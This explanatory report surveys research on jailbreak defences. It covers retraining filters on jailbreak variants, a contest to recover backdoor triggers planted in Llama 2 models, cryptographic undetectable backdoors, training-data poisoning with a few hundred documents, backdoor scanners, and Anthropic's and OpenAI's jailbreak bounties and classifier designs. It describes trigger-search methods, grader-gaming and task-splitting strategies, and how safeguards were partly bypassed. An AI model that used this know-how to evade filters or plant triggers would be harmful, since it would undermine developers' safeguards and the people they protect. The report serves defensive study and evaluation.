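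Much of the filter's improvement came from training on the generated variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants. A simpler defence, which searched for telltale text patterns, also cut the success of familiar strategies more than 15-fold after one example, but it was much less effective against the altered versions.

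Retraining the filter only slightly increased refusals of harmless WildChat conversations. Peng and colleagues point out that the increase may be larger on other harmless conversations, because the retrained filter had been trained on WildChat and the original probably hadn't.

The altered versions were also modifications of strategies the filter had already seen, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't measure how well the filter would handle a new strategy. The method also depends on the developer noticing a successful jailbreak soon afterwards. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to intervene.

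*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in a commercial product, a filter from the Chinese company Sangfor that retrains on weaknesses found in live traffic and in the company's own tests. Over two months, the filter closed 14 of 15 new weaknesses without engineers having to take over. The exception was an attack using languages that the models writing the training data handle poorly. The rounds described in the paper took 16 to 24 hours each, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

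Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a new weakness, so it isn't evidence that one example is enough outside the laboratory. Sangfor's staff still confirm each weakness before retraining begins, because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

### How to look for a shared cause

Ming and colleagues' results also show that a patch for one technique can do little against another. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, the original filter had an F1 score of 58 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed threats and false alarms. Five rounds of retraining on other weaknesses, two of them jailbreak techniques, raised the score to only 69. The sixth round targeted the mathematical disguise and raised the score to 97. The same round also raised the score from 77 to 92 on a separately produced set of mathematical disguises.

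So the patch covered many requests within one technique, while the earlier patches left most of the weakness in place. The techniques may have exploited separate flaws, or they may have shared a flaw that retraining on any one technique didn't fix. A list of successful patches looks the same in both cases, so developers may patch every jailbreak they see, even hundreds of them, without learning whether the jailbreaks share a single cause. An attacker who finds such a cause can keep producing jailbreaks that developers haven't yet seen.

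A tester looking for a shared cause would have to record each result by request, technique and filter, because averages don't show where successes overlap. In the table above, model-written prompts and disguised requests passed OpenAI's filter at almost the same rate, 34% and 35%. If both techniques succeeded on the same requests, together they would get about 35% of requests past the filter, and the likely explanation would be that the filter handles certain topics badly. If their successes were independent, they would get about 57% past it. Xin and colleagues' averages are consistent with either possibility.

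Comparing jailbreak techniques requires leaving some out of a detector's training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one category of jailbreak at a time and trained a detector on the rest. The detector did worst on the category least like the others, missing 8% of attempts. A low miss rate on a held-out category suggests that it shares features with the categories in training, so a single patch might cover both.

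Comparing filters can reveal weaknesses shared by several products. In Young's test, 291 of the 1,445 prompts got past at least seven of the ten filters. Most of these prompts used role-play or presented the request as research. Since the filters came from several companies, one possible explanation is that they were trained on similar data. Ambiguous prompts with doubtful labels would produce the same pattern, however.

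The tester also needs requests that played no part in finding the jailbreak. Piet and colleagues built this check into a second detector, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to several other known harmful requests, and checks whether a model now answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the regularly retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. It suits jailbreaks with a fixed, detachable text better than strategies that rewrite the whole prompt for each request.

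Fomin left whole datasets out of training because new prompts from the same datasets may be too similar to the training prompts to be a good test. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to label a prompt correctly.

Even a complete table of this kind would cover only the techniques the testers thought to include. Testing them one at a time also leaves out combinations of techniques, which FAR.AI included when it estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

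## A competition to find triggers planted in language models

A tester who finds no universal jailbreak usually can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Testers can separate the two by planting a trigger and asking other people to find it. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) ran such a contest alongside a conference on machine-learning security and describe it in *Competition Report*. The triggers switched off the language models' own refusals, and there was no separate content filter.

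### What the organisers planted

The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to prefer the answers that people rated higher. They also poisoned a quarter of the training data by adding a secret string to the questions and marking the harmful answers as better. Each model learned to refuse harmful requests unless its own secret string followed the request.

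Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. A string could not contain instructions or make the model repeat the same harmful reply to every question. The organisers added each string to 2,300 held-out questions, and a reward model, which gives safer answers higher numbers, scored the replies. These scores were averaged for each of the five models, and the entry with the lowest total won.

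The contest drew 12 valid entries. The organisers also scored the unaltered questions and the planted triggers, so this table shows how far the best entry on each model moved from the first score towards the second.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 97% |
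| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 98% |

Across all five models, the winning team, TML, closed 91% of the gap, and the runner-up, Krystof Mitka, closed 84%. Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly and all but the last character of model 5's. The third team closed 65%. Five of the 12 entries closed less than a quarter of the gap, and one of those scored slightly worse than using no trigger.

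Model 1's planted trigger was the strongest of the five, pushing the model's score down to −12. None of the 12 entries resembled it, and the best of them lowered the score only two-thirds as far. The organisers could tell that the entries fell short because they knew the planted trigger. An observer who had seen only the entries might have concluded that no string could push the score much below −7.

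Entrants could also succeed without finding the planted trigger. TML's string for model 4 shared no token with the planted one, but the reward model rated its answers as more harmful than those from the planted trigger. A second team's string also beat that model's planted trigger, though by less. No entry did so on the other four models, and Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how badly a model can behave. That conclusion seems too confident, because the contest had only 12 entries and several achieved almost nothing. However, entrants could search with the same reward model that later graded them, so part of TML's lead may come from quirks of the grader.

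The scores are averages, so a string that made every answer moderately harmful could tie with one that made half of the answers extremely harmful. The leaderboard therefore can't show how many entries would have passed a threshold like FAR.AI's 75% of requests.

### What the entrants could see

The entrants had far more information and resources than an outsider attacking a commercial system. They knew that every model contained a trigger and how long it could be. They could download the models, the reward model, 42,000 example questions and code for testing a candidate. A month before the deadline, the organisers told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. All five teams that applied for a computing grant received one, and two of the three prizewinning teams depended on theirs.

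It helped most that the five models had the same starting point. The two best teams compared the models to see which tokens the training had affected unusually strongly, since a trigger's tokens appeared abnormally often in the poisoned data. For four of the models, this let TML reduce a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. For model 1 it left 480, which may be one reason the team did worst there. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders will rarely have a set of sister models to compare, and they call for methods that work without one.

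### Too many strings and too little feedback

Without such a shortcut, the number of possible strings is enormous. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

strings of five tokens. Someone who could test a million of them per second would need about a billion years to test them all. Reducing the vocabulary to 62 tokens leaves about 900 million strings, and even 480 tokens leave only about 25 trillion.

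A one-token trigger is much easier to find, because a searcher can try every token in the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for add-ons to image generators, and it ranked the planted token first in 89% of cases.

The difficulty of a search also depends on what the searcher learns from each failed attempt. Suppose exactly one five-token string works. The table shows how many guesses a searcher might need under three kinds of reply to each guess.

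| What the searcher learns from each guess | Guesses needed at most |
|---|---|
| whether the whole string is right | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| how many of the five tokens are right and in the right place | 160,000 |
| which half of the remaining strings contains the trigger | 75 |

In the middle row, the searcher can settle one position at a time, with at most 32,000 guesses for each of the five.

The feedback entrants received was less tidy than in the middle row, but it also distinguished better failures from worse ones. The reward model scored every answer, so an entrant could keep the better of two unsuccessful strings and try to improve it. In the organisers' own trials before the contest, random strings closed about 17% of the gap on average. One team's entry for model 1 closed 45%.

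An outsider usually sees only whether a filter blocked or passed a request. Suppose a filter blocks any request with a score above 0.5, and three candidates reduce a request's score from 0.99 to 0.98, 0.80 and 0.51. The third almost succeeded, but the outsider gets the same refusal all three times. If one candidate in a billion works, ten million random attempts have a 99% chance of producing nothing but refusals. Those refusals would rule out the candidates tried without showing which came closest.

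A filter's verdicts are more informative when some attempts already succeed. Xin and colleagues tested an automated technique against OpenAI's moderation filter. It sometimes succeeded even without using the filter's verdicts, so it had both successes and failures to learn from, and using the verdicts roughly tripled its success rate. A lack of feedback therefore protects a strong filter much better than a weak one.

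Many planted triggers also work in altered form, which gives a searcher more targets. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested shortened versions of a planted trigger on three model families. In the smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, one token from the trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. A larger Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Microsoft's Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful responses.

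This tolerance helps a searcher, but often not enough. If any five-token string with at least three of the right tokens in the right places worked, about one random string in three trillion would succeed. That is ten billion times as many as if all five had to match, but still far too few for someone who has to send each guess to a commercial service.

### Triggers that cryptography can hide

The strings in the contest were hard to find in practice, but nothing guaranteed this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can guarantee that triggers are hard to find, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on their existence, though nobody has proved it.

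Given that assumption, the theorem covers every procedure for training a classifier. A malicious trainer can produce a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honestly trained one by querying it. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key:

1. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs beside an ordinary classifier.
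2. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature.
3. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the classifier answers as usual.
4. Someone with the secret key alters an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature. The checker then overrides the classifier's answer.

This is the most extreme form of the feedback problem, because an almost correct signature fails just as a random one does. Someone with a complete copy of the classifier might notice the signature checker, but they couldn't forge a signature, so the copy wouldn't help them find a working input. Seeing some working inputs wouldn't help them produce new ones either, because each signature fits only its own message. Someone with the key, however, can reuse the backdoor to make new working inputs, rather than relying on a fixed trigger.

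A second theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who has the classifier's full description and its training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It covers a simple method called random Fourier features, which trains only the last layer of a small network and leaves the first layer random. The trainer follows the method exactly, except for tampering with the random numbers. In this case the secret is a fixed pattern that works on any input, so it is a trigger in the ordinary sense, and anyone who sees it used once can reuse it.

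These results apply to content filters, which are classifiers, and are most relevant to a company that gets its filter from a supplier it doesn't trust. They aren't evidence that honest training produces undetectable triggers by accident. The second theorem doesn't cover the large networks in current use, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the classifier's answers. It works if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker can alter an input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

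### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Outsiders may also be able to plant a trigger, by inserting text into the public web, where developers collect much of their training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

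They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The trigger in those models only made them write gibberish. The team tested compliance with harmful requests separately, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included poisoned examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, this held even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuned Llama still refused most harmful requests that were followed by a string similar to the trigger but incorrect. So some planted triggers have to be matched more exactly than those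 that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

The contest's winning methods may not work as well elsewhere. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data to make the triggers strong, and the two best teams relied on the traces this left. Rando and colleagues note that 5% is enough for a successful attack, and they leave open whether the same methods would work at lower rates. Fewer poisoned examples would presumably leave fainter traces.

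A few hundred documents may not be enough to compromise a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

### Scanning a model for planted triggers

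Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, avoids searching the whole vocabulary, a search they call computationally infeasible. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, which often include the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in those fragments.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable, and the model processes the trigger's tokens largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
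4. It ranks the strings by how closely their effects match this pattern.

In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The clean sample is small, so even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

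Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only as an online service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. When the trigger made models write insecure code, whose wording varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. A universal jailbreak trigger is probably also harder to reconstruct, because the harmful answer is different for every request.

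The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may not always happen. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. They tested it on two of the contest's models. With the planted trigger present, the difference was 65 standard deviations above normal in one model and 95 in the other.

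Without the trigger, the method could still show that these models handled some kinds of prompt unusually. But Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to help a defender find an arbitrary memorised string, because prompts that resemble the string give no clues to it. So even someone who can read every activation may learn that a model is suspicious without learning how to trigger it.

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, should offer more clues to anyone searching for them. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

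A defender may not need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites activation probes that detected when a test model was about to misbehave, even though they were built without knowledge of the trigger. Such a probe could stop a harmful answer while the model is in use, but it would not show the developer in advance that the model contained a trigger.

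### Planted and accidental weaknesses

Most weaknesses in a commercial filter are probably accidents of training, and they may be easier or harder to find than a planted string. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit an accidental weakness, whereas their backdoors require a secret key. Their backdoors also need much smaller changes to the input. If an input has d features, exploiting an accidental weakness typically takes a change of about √d, while using their backdoor takes about d^ε for some small ε. With 10,000 features and an ε of 0.1, those changes are about 100 and 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

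Accidental weaknesses may also be more numerous. The image classifiers that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied each had many universal patterns, and a searcher needs to find only one. A person could also guess the causes of some accidental weaknesses. For example, some guards learned from their training data to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. An arbitrary string chosen by an adversary can't be guessed in this way.

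Other differences made the contest easier than a search for an accidental weakness. The entrants knew that a trigger existed, and heavy poisoning had left traces of it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors that researchers build for their own tests may be easier to expose than behaviour that emerges naturally. Because some differences made the contest easier and others made it harder, it provides no estimate of how long it takes to find an accidental weakness in a filter.

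The result for model 1 is more general, because it depends only on a broad weakness existing and the search missing it. Twelve entries were made with full access to the model and a numerical score for every attempt, yet they did not show how strongly a single string could affect the model. This is true however the weakness arose, although its origin may affect how often such failures happen.

Nobody planted TML's string for model 4. It might be an accidental weakness, or a side effect of the poisoning, which can make a model respond to words other than the intended trigger. An unpoisoned copy of the model would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the organisers didn't include one. Such a copy would also have shown how often entrants reported a convincing trigger in a model that had none.

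## Bounties for a universal jailbreak, 2025 and 2026

People who attack a commercial filter for a reward don't know whether a universal jailbreak exists, whereas entrants in the trigger contest knew that every model contained a weakness. Anthropic paid for two such searches against its first Constitutional Classifiers: an invitation-only bounty on a prototype and a public demonstration in February 2025. OpenAI has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks since July 2025 but has published much less about them.

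### How Anthropic built its first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started from a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. It lists kinds of content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, the classifiers would block too many harmless requests.

The team then used language models to turn these rules into training data:

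1. A version of Claude without safety training wrote questions in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The team filtered out any refusals.
2. Software varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks.
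4. The team added harmless requests written by contractors, to keep false alarms down.

The team fine-tuned language models on this data to serve as the input and output classifiers. The output classifier receives only the answer, so it could miss one written in a code. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. During training, it made a prediction after every token, and the team compared each prediction with the label of the whole answer:

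loss = λ · L + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after token t. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label, and the sum runs over all tokens. L is the usual next-token prediction loss, which helps stabilise training, and λ sets its weight.

The definition of pₜ changed during training. If sₜ is the classifier's raw score after token t, then

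pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of the training. At the start, each score counted separately, which made learning stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counted, because in use a single score above the threshold stops the answer for good. In an automated test of the later version, about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts obtained harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer.

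This was Anthropic's design in January 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented its successor.

### The invited bounty

The table compares the two tests. An "unguarded" answer comes from a model without safeguards.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
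| Target questions | ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Needed to pass a question | at least half the score of an average unguarded answer | enough detail in common with an unguarded answer |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Best partial results | nine reports that passed seven to nine questions | two people who passed all eight, but not with a universal jailbreak |
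| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

Anthropic ran the invited bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report passed. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

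For each question, the team listed the key points that unguarded answers usually contained, and a language model counted how many appeared in a participant's answer. For most of the programme, participants could find out which answers had passed and then resubmit once. They also knew how the system was designed.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and the team set aside 28, most of which were inapplicable or on the wrong subject. None of the other 85 passed all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded answer, no report passed more than five. No participant passed more than six at that standard, even with all their reports combined.

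The reports yielded no universal jailbreak partly because each had to pass all ten questions to count as one. Nine reports passed at least seven at the half-score standard, so they would have met the majority rule that Anthropic later adopted. However, Sharma and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Participants asked vaguer, harmless-sounding questions and collected long answers that happened to contain many of the key points. On one question, where unguarded answers averaged 9.2 points out of 12, a submission scored 8 without mentioning the hazardous substance. The team reviewed high-scoring answers by hand and judged many too vague to act on, though outsiders can check this judgement only against the few examples in the paper.

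One report appeared universal at first, but the team traced it to a deployment mistake that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The team didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, and it means the count of zero applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system that participants faced.

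### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened the demonstration to the public on 3 February 2025, with the eight questions as successive levels. The company's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as the total number of participants, so that total probably excludes people who failed at the first level. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

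Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Sharma and colleagues judged that one, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and the prompt for the last question included parts of the answer. The other two got answers to every question, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition. Anthropic paid all four.

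The automated grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and participants could usually try again.

The four seem to have needed several days to learn how to pass every level. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing on the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. The prizes may also have attracted more effort later in the week. Either way, if the test had ended after five days, nobody would have passed every level.

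The prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, may have been no harder to break than the system in the demonstration. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. The tests also used different questions and participants, which weakens the comparison further.

Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

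### Why most successes were partial

A universal jailbreak has to work on every question. Only four reports in the invited bounty passed the most resistant one, so at most four could have passed all ten.

Many of the partial successes were still fairly broad. A little over a third of the 85 reports passed the easiest question. If reports had independently passed every question at about that rate, only about two would have passed seven or more. Nine did, even though the other questions were harder. Some participants had apparently found an approach that worked on most questions but failed on a few.

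Disguising a question can also make the answer less useful. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the bounty's prompts and tested them on several versions of the system, using the half-score standard:

| System | Prompts that obtained an adequate answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
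| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even a model willing to answer anything adequately answered only about one prompt in six. The team suspects participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak must hide the request from the classifiers while keeping it clear enough for the model to answer, which is presumably harder for some questions than others.

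The payment rule also encouraged partial results. Participants earned money for each question they passed, and an answer with half the detail earned as much as a complete one. Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might have found stronger attacks if more detailed answers had paid more.

### Why a reusable bypass is more dangerous

Developers offer bounties for universal jailbreaks because they worry most about a model helping a non-expert carry out a complex scientific process. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person can't check the model's answers and so needs them to be reliable. The answers must also be detailed and cover nearly all the questions that arise along the way. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, while a prompt that works only once leaves the person stuck at the next step.

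They illustrate the argument with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the person has a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. For the guarded system, they assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half the detail, based on their most successful participant. The chance of completing a step is then

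0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 for an unguarded model. The gap is small for one step but grows with each further step:

| Steps | Success with an unguarded model | Success with the guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

These figures use average chances. Sharma and colleagues simulated the model instead and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. They call the model illustrative and say that using their best participant's results probably overstates what attackers can do.

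The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that one failed step ruins the project. Suppose instead that a person can recognise a failure and retry each step once, and that the retry succeeds or fails independently of the first attempt. The chance of completing 50 steps is then about 7% with the guarded model and 88% with an unguarded one, a 13-fold difference instead of a 36,000-fold one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking further questions. The true effect of retries is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because a question that the classifiers block once is likely to be blocked again. Still, the model gives much stronger support to the claim that broad access matters more in long projects than to any particular number.

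While the demonstration was running, the programmer Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic had offered the bounty for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

Anthropic's own model gives this objection some support. In that model, an expert who lacks only one piece of knowledge has a one-step project, and the guarded system lowers the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. Some steps are also much more important than others. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that malicious actors would need answered, but their bounty paid by the number of questions passed, so passing the most critical question earned no more than passing the easiest.

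Someone could also divide a hazardous task into parts that each look harmless, as some bounty participants tried to do. A filter that judges one exchange at a time may have no good reason to block any of the parts. Sharma and colleagues reply that the answers participants got by rewording questions to sound harmless lacked the context and detail needed to act on them. This is a reasonable reply for the non-expert they have in mind, but an expert might be able to supply the missing context.

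OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that the company has placed barriers throughout the chain. These include automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations, which could catch a harmful task split into parts that a filter on single exchanges would miss. But these systems have to link the parts, and they can't detect what a user learns from another company's model or from a textbook. Sharma and colleagues also recommend combining their classifiers with monitoring and rapid repairs.

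### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI began its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Its announcements describe these programmes:

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | ten | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | five | $25,000 |
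| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | not stated | $50,000 |

Only invited or approved researchers can take part. The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties both offered the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. The April 2026 terms don't include that prize, but OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial successes.

The GPT-5.5 bounty required a jailbreak to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and it covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Even a well-documented failure to find a jailbreak there would therefore be weak evidence about the same model in ChatGPT, where the safeguards might differ.

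In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. It didn't say whether anyone had won the original prize, and no result of the GPT-5.5 bounty appears to be public. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the last weeks of testing. This might mean that nobody had yet won the original prize, which the April terms reserved for the first winner. But the July announcement doesn't limit the new reward to the first winner, so OpenAI could also have offered it after someone had won.

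OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically. For GPT-5.6, the search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, repairs the weakness and tests the system again.

### What non-disclosure terms hide

Participants in OpenAI's bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Publishing a universal jailbreak could help people misuse the model before the company fixes it, but the agreement also prevents participants from describing their failed attempts or saying how long they tried.

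An outsider who hears of no winner therefore can't tell whether many skilled people searched for months and found nothing, or only a few people tried. Someone may also have won without an announcement. The less likely OpenAI would be to announce a win, the weaker the evidence that nobody won. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that someone found a universal jailbreak. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to 33% if OpenAI would announce half of all wins, but leaves it at 50% if OpenAI would never announce one.

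A company can publish useful figures without publishing a jailbreak. Anthropic reported the number of participants, their estimated hours and their partial successes for both of its tests, and it named the demonstration's winners. OpenAI released a similar summary of other testing, reporting that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports while testing safeguards around the time ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were released, and that some of them led to fixes.

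Outsiders also can't see how OpenAI decides what counts as a "true universal jailbreak". In Anthropic's demonstration, four participants obtained answers to every question, but the company accepted only one method as clearly universal. Readers know about the other three cases and can disagree with where Anthropic drew the line. If OpenAI rejected similar submissions, its terms would prevent the participants from saying so.

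## Anthropic's second-generation classifiers and the rate of discovered bypasses

After the bounty for invited testers of its prototype and the public demonstration of February 2025, Anthropic kept paying outsiders to attack new versions of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports the results for four successive systems. It counts attempts as well as successes, which makes it possible to compare how often people found a serious bypass in each system.

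The original design's two classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and further testing had shown that this left weaknesses many jailbreaks could exploit.

### Judging the request and the answer together

The first fix was an exchange classifier, a filter that judges an answer together with the request that prompted it. It reads the request alone first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. This lets it recognise an answer that is hazardous only given the request.

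The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team took the existing input classifier, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and let it read the answers too. It replaced both old classifiers, although it could have run alongside the output classifier. Red-teamers then found serious bypasses about half as often per attempt. But the filter used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

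The second repair, a two-stage cascade, reduced that cost. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. Since a flag from the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, the developer can set the first threshold low. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. It cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, so the average exchange cost

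1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what it would have cost to run the second stage on everything. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier.

A cascade of this kind can't catch more than its second stage would if it were run on every exchange. It may catch less, because exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag never reach the second. The first stage's low threshold for flagging makes such misses rarer but doesn't rule them out.

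### Reading the model's activations

The third repair replaced the cheap first classifier with an activation probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations. At each token t, the probe computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned in training. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. The probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations. Using Google's Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

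A single word can make the raw score jump, so the team trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, which still counts as probably harmless. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and needs to store only one number.

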